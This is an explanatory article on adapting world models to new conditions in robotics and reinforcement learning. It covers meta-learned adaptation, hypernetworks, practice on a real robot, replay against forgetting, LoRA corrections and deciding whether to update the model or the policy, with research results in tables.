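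Nagabandi and colleagues tested the method on a small six-legged robot. They recorded about 30 minutes of random movement on each of three surfaces: carpet, styrofoam and artificial turf. They then introduced conditions that were not in the training data by removing a leg, putting the robot on a slope, giving it a load to pull or adding an error to its measured position. The robot followed its path much better with the adaptive model than with an ordinary one. The adaptive model also did better than an ordinary model that received similar updates while the robot moved, so the preparation mattered as well as the updates. On the three familiar surfaces, the adaptive and ordinary models performed about equally well.

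After every step, this method discards the adjusted weights and starts again from θ. Errors therefore can't build up over many updates, but a robot that loses a leg has to infer the loss again at each step from its most recent movements.

Palafox and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replace the inner update with a hypernetwork, a second network that takes a small batch of recent transitions and outputs a correction to the world model's weights in a single pass. They train both networks together on a family of simulated environments, such as 20 versions of a walking robot with different motor strengths.

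The hypernetwork and ordinary gradient training each adapted the model using the same three episodes of random actions, between 7.5 and 75 seconds of data. The hypernetwork's corrections worked nearly as well as giving the model the true motor strength or goal position. With many gradient steps, ordinary training made performance collapse, even for a model that already received the true setting as an input, which suggests that the extra training was fitting noise in the small dataset.

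Palafox and Fridovich-Keil acknowledge that the hypernetwork learns to produce corrections only for environments it has trained on. In effect, it identifies which known condition the robot is in. This approach suits a motor that weakens within the range covered in training, but it might not suit a missing leg. Nagabandi and colleagues' tests are better evidence of adaptation to unfamiliar conditions, although their model used measured positions and speeds rather than images.

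### Practice on a real robot

A model that wasn't prepared for quick adaptation can still be adapted if the robot practises for longer. In *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World*, Feng, Hansen and colleagues (2023) trained world models for three tasks, using 120 to 216 recordings of a robot arm for each task. The arm then used each model to plan up to 20 new attempts, and the researchers trained the model further on the results.

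Half of each training batch came from the old recordings and half from the new attempts. With 200 old recordings and one new one of the same length, random sampling would take only 0.5% of the examples from the new recording. Even after 20 attempts, that share would rise to only 9%.

The planner also subtracted a penalty when five value networks gave different estimates for an action. As the new data brought the estimates closer together, the penalty shrank, so the robot could become less cautious without anyone changing a setting. The table shows success rates, each from 18 test attempts.

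| Task | Before practice | After 10 attempts | After 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 72% | 94% | 89% |
| Pick up an object | 0% | 33% | 50% |
| Put a pot in a sink | 11% | 56% | 78% |
| Pick up an object among unfamiliar ones | 22% | 56% | 67% |
| Pick up an object of a new colour | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without the penalty and the other changes, the same kind of model reached 78%, 28% and 61% on the first three tasks after 20 attempts.

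The last row shows how practice can fail. The robot received a reward only when it succeeded, and with the new colour the initial model never led to a success, so its attempts contained no example of what it was supposed to achieve. A robot can still improve from a starting success rate of zero, as it did in ordinary picking, where the rate reached 50%, but it has to succeed by chance at some point during practice.

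Practice can also make up for a lack of variety in the recordings. For the reaching task, Feng and colleagues trained one model on 100 recordings of similar behaviour and another on the same recordings plus 20 exploratory ones. Before practice, the first model never succeeded and the second succeeded 72% of the time. After 20 practice attempts, both reached 89%. The exploratory recordings would have prevented many failed attempts, but in this simple task they made no difference to the final success rate.

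### Learning more without forgetting

An update reduces the error on the current batch. If the batch contains only new conditions, nothing in the loss prevents the update from making predictions worse under the old conditions. Researchers call a sudden loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting. Training the one-weight model on ice would completely erase what it had learned about carpet, because θ can't be both 1 and 0.6.

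The usual defence is replay, which means mixing stored earlier experience into each batch. Storing everything takes too much memory, so the choice of what to keep matters. *ARROW* (Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues, 2026) divides the memory of a DreamerV3 agent into two buffers of about 262,000 observations each. One holds the most recent experience. The other holds 512 recorded pieces of 512 steps each, chosen at random from everything the agent has done. The method gives each piece a random number when it arrives and keeps those with the highest numbers, so an old piece is as likely to be in the buffer as a new one.

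The agent learned six Atari games one after another, including *Ms. Pac-Man*, *Boxing* and *Enduro*. It forgot substantially less than a standard DreamerV3 agent with the same total memory, and earlier games helped both agents learn later ones about equally. An agent without a world model also showed little forgetting, but it had hardly learned the games. A forgetting score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well the agent learned the games.

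Random selection preserves the proportions of past experience, which is a weakness when important events are rare. After six games of equal length, the long-term buffer holds about 85 pieces from each. If one in 200 of a game's pieces contains a certain kind of accident, there is a 65% chance that the buffer holds none of them (0.995⁸⁵ ≈ 0.65). Replay can then preserve the model's accuracy on ordinary play while its accuracy on the accident declines.

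Replay also depends on the model's inputs showing which conditions apply. Carpet and ice look different, so a larger network can learn a separate rule for each, but the box with the hidden weight looks the same as the ordinary box. If the model's only input is the current image and it trains on equal amounts of data from both boxes, its best prediction under squared error is the average of the two motions, which is wrong for both. To predict each motion correctly, the model would need a memory of how the box responded to earlier pushes, or a separate correction for each box.

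Forgetting in the policy is a different problem from forgetting in the world model. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) attributes forgetting to the policy and proposes rehearsing old tasks in rollouts from the world model. This could work only as long as the model's predictions for those tasks remain accurate.

### How many examples does one rule take?

*How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (Onoda, Kawano et al., 2026) measured the speed of continual learning one rule at a time. It used ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, whose rules players have to discover. For example, a tile might rotate any object placed on it.

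The researchers trained a world model with 35 million parameters on some of the games and tested it on others. In each test, the model followed the recorded moves of a human player. It predicted the next image, then received the real one and trained for 20 steps on a mixture of recent and older moves. The researchers scored 69 rules, looking only at the cells that each rule changed. (Copying the previous image would get 98.8% of all cells right, so accuracy over the whole image would reveal almost nothing.)

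The table shows accuracy averaged over the first 10 and the first 100 occurrences of a rule.

| Model | First 10 occurrences | First 100 occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on other games, no updates | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| Updated, but not trained on other games | 16.4% | 36.8% |
| Trained on other games and updated | 53.1% | 73.8% |

Fast learning required both the earlier training and the updates. Even so, only about a fifth of the rules reached an average accuracy of 70% within ten occurrences. Half of the rules reached that accuracy within 36 occurrences, and 62% of the rules did within 100.

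In another test, the researchers removed every example of one rule from the replay data but kept the number of updates the same. The model's accuracy on that rule stayed close to that of a model with no updates, even though the updates covered the rest of the game. This suggests that hours of uneventful practice may not teach a robot about a rare failure it never encounters.

The model generalized only partly from what it learned. It predicted familiar moves from new positions better than moves in a new direction or clicks on a new kind of object. Still, the updates made it more useful for choosing actions. On a scale of 0 to 100, a program exploring the games scored 0.17 for efficiency without the model, 0.21 when guided by the model without updates, and 0.52 when guided by the updated model. With perfect predictions, the same program scored only 1.44, so most of the remaining difficulty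 lies in exploring, working out the goal and planning.

These games are deterministic, and the image shows nearly everything that matters. A robot's contacts with objects are noisier and partly hidden, so its model may need more examples of each effect.

### Small corrections to a frozen model

One way to limit both forgetting and overfitting is to freeze the trained weights and learn a small correction. The most common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced for language models in 2021. Suppose one layer of a network multiplies its input x by a matrix W. LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

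h = Wx + BAx

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. With a rank of 8, B has 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 1,000 columns. Training then adjusts 16,000 numbers, or 1.6% of the total in W. A reduces the input to eight numbers, so the correction can depend only on those eight. This is enough if the new conditions change the dynamics in a simple way, but a more complicated change may need a higher rank.

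Low-rank corrections reduce the number of trained parameters by a smaller fraction in small networks. For a 64 by 64 matrix, a rank-8 correction has a quarter as many parameters as the full matrix. Palafox and Fridovich-Keil used a hypernetwork to generate such corrections for a model of roughly 53,000 parameters that had to control two different simulated bodies. The return rose from 548 at rank 1 to 817 at rank 8 and 917 at rank 32, but at rank 32 the correction had 72% as many parameters as the model itself.

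In Onoda and colleagues' games, LoRA with a rank of 64 did slightly better than updating all the weights over the first 10 occurrences (55.3% against 53.1%) and slightly worse over the first 100 (72.2% against 73.8%). Updating only the last two blocks of the network did worse in both cases. LoRA can also be an intermediate stage in training. To build the driving model ReSim, Yang and colleagues first trained a video model to continue ordinary driving scenes. They then froze it and trained only a LoRA correction and the part that processes the car's path, using low-resolution video. Finally, they trained all the weights at full resolution.

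Suliga and colleagues compared several ways to correct their box-pushing model. Their own method adds small trainable branches inside the layers that predict the next latent, and a small network that corrects the final prediction. Together these have 29 million parameters, about 4.5% as many as the frozen predictor. Besides hiding a weight in the box, they laid a cloth under half of the track to make the friction uneven. The table gives success rates after collecting data from three attempts.

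| Trained part | Simulation, hidden weight | Robot, hidden weight | Robot, cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| All predictor weights | 28% | 20% | 100% |
| LoRA | 33% | 30% | 67% |
| Branches and output correction | 57% | 90% | 100% |

Full fine-tuning handled the cloth perfectly but mostly failed with the hidden weight, so an adaptation method that works for one physical change may not work for another. The method with both corrections did best, although its simulated success rate had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points across training runs.

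As with missed grasps, a correction can greatly reduce average prediction error and still leave the decisive part of the prediction wrong. Suliga and colleagues trained one correction on the ordinary box and another on the box with the weight, then tested both on the weighted box in simulation. The ordinary-box correction achieved 95% of the weighted-box correction's error reduction in the side camera's view and 72% in the wrist camera's view. Yet the robot succeeded in only 6% of attempts with the ordinary-box correction, compared with 72% with the weighted-box correction. Most of the error reduction therefore came from fixing a general mismatch between the model and the scene, and only the small remainder captured the effects of the weight that mattered for the task.

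Freezing the original weights doesn't prevent forgetting while a correction is active. In simulation, the correction for the weighted box reduced success on the ordinary box from 85% to 54%. Removing the correction restores the original model exactly, which is an advantage over changing all the weights, but the robot needs a way to detect when to remove it.

### A separate correction for each condition

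Several projects address this problem by keeping several specialized parts and choosing among them. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025), a review of LoRA methods, describes designs that train several corrections and a router, a small network that weights each correction according to the input. *InstructVLA* (2025), a model that controls robots from images and instructions, uses a similar router to balance a correction for actions with one for language.

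*World Model Implanting for Test-time Adaptation of Embodied Agents* (2025) applies the idea to whole world models. It freezes several models, each trained in a different domain, and trains only a small module that combines them. The paper reports better results than the alternatives in unfamiliar scenes and tasks, both without new data and with 1, 5 or 10 demonstrations.

A router can choose correctly only if its input reveals the conditions. It might recognize the cloth from the first image, but it couldn't recognize the hidden weight until the robot had pushed the box, so the first push would rely on a guess. Guessing is acceptable when pushing a box on a table, but perhaps not when driving a car on an icy road. Suliga and colleagues trained a separate correction for each condition and left storing and reusing several corrections to future work.

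### Which part needs the update?

New data can help very little if fine-tuning updates the wrong part of the model. Hansen and Wang fine-tuned their model on recordings of random actions from the ten tasks that were not in its training data. When they updated only the dynamics model, its rollouts were still 11.3 decibels worse than repeating the last real frame, or about 13 times the squared error. When they also updated the tokenizer, using the same recordings, the rollouts were 2.7 decibels better than repeating the frame.

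The tokenizer was the bottleneck. When frozen, it reconstructed images from these tasks at only 17.2 decibels, compared with 35.8 after fine-tuning, so even a perfect dynamics model would have started from a corrupted scene.

Suliga and colleagues also kept their encoder, DINOv3, frozen, without comparable harm. This is probably because DINOv3 had much broader training than Hansen and Wang's tokenizer, and because the hidden weight changed the physics but not the appearance of the scene. If a model poorly reconstructs real images from the new conditions, updating the tokenizer should come first.

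Sometimes the world model is adequate and the policy is at fault. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *AdaWM*, propose a rule for deciding between them in driving. Their theory limits the loss of performance in a new task by the sum of two kinds of mismatch. One is the distance between the model's dynamics and the true dynamics, and the other is the distance between the present policy and the best policy for the new task. At each step, the method estimates both and updates the dynamics model if

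dynamics mismatch > C × policy mismatch

and updates the policy otherwise. The constant C sets the balance. The method updates the dynamics model with a variant of LoRA. It treats the policy as a weighted mixture of smaller networks and adjusts only the weights of the mixture.

Wang and colleagues pretrained a driving agent on right turns in moderate traffic in the CARLA simulator. They then fine-tuned it for an hour on other manoeuvres and measured how often it reached its destination without a collision.

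| New task | No update | Policy only | World model only | Alternating | AdaWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout, moderate traffic | 40% | 72% | 60% | 52% | 82% |
| Right turn, dense traffic, new town | 32% | 63% | 48% | 50% | 66% |
| Left turn, moderate traffic | 28% | 61% | 68% | 60% | 72% |
| Left turn, dense traffic | 35% | 61% | 63% | 58% | 70% |

Updating the policy alone worked better for the roundabout and the right turn, while updating the world model alone worked better for the left turns. This is probably because a left turn crosses oncoming traffic, so the model needs to predict movements that hardly mattered in right turns. In the right turn, which had dense traffic, the manoeuvre was familiar, and the agent may mainly have needed to time it differently. Simply alternating between the two updates was never the best choice. Wang and colleagues also found that updating one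 part alone could increase the mismatch in the other.

With C = 5, the value used in the table, AdaWM did best on all four tasks, beating the better of the two single updates by 3 to 10 percentage points. With C = 2 or C = 50, it did no better than the better single update on any task. The best policy for a new task also isn't known in advance, so the method compares the current policy with the pretrained one instead. This measures how much the policy has changed, which is only a rough guide to how much it still needs to change.

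The evidence is therefore stronger for matching the update to the fault than for this particular rule. In the tokenizer comparison, results from the same data differed by 14 decibels, and in the driving experiments, the more useful update varied from task to task.

### What a few observations leave out

A few attempts can miss rare outcomes. If a robot misses 2% of its grasps, there is a 36% chance that 50 practice grasps include no misses (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). Half of the rules in Onoda and colleagues' games needed no more than 36 occurrences to reach the target accuracy. If a type of missed grasp also took 36 examples to learn, the robot would need about 1,800 grasps to collect them. Three attempts were enough for the weighted box because every push showed the effect of the weight.

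Dangerous events are harder to adapt to, because an agent may have to encounter a danger to learn about it through practice. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent corrects an overestimated action by trying it and getting a poor result. This is acceptable when a robot gripper misses an object. In the AdaWM experiments, however, the driving agent began its new tasks with success rates of 28% to 40%, so most of its early drives ended in a collision or failed to reach the destination, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

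Penalizing a robot for actions whose outcomes its model is uncertain about is safer but slows learning, because it steers the robot away from the actions that would improve its model most. Feng and colleagues found that some penalty almost always helped, but a very strong one could harm learning during practice.

A trained system can also be adapted without any practice by the robot. The method in *A Recipe for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Manipulation* (2025) fine-tunes a simulator-trained system on a small set of successful demonstrations from the real environment. However, these demonstrations contain no failures, and the update changes the encoder and the policy without correcting the predicted dynamics. Altered demonstrations could supply failures safely in a simulator, as they did for grasping, but what a model learns there may not carry over to the real environment. When Suliga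 and colleagues trained their correction for the weighted box in simulation and used it on the real robot, the robot never succeeded.

The last step of the loop is to check old skills, which is easy to neglect. Hansen and Wang fine-tuned their model on ten familiar tasks along with the ten new ones, and planning scores on the familiar tasks rose from 0.256 to at least 0.286 with every source of data. But the model had originally learned 200 tasks, and the study gives no results for the other 190 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also changed the tokenizer, so the latents for those 190 tasks may have shifted, and the dynamics model had no data from those tasks to help it adjust.

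Testing every skill after every update would take a lot of time, and a short test can miss a serious decline in performance. If a robot succeeds in all 30 attempts at an old task, its true failure rate could be almost 10% (at 95% confidence). If an update raised the failure rate from 0.1% to 2%, the robot would still have about a 55% chance of succeeding in all 30 attempts (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55).
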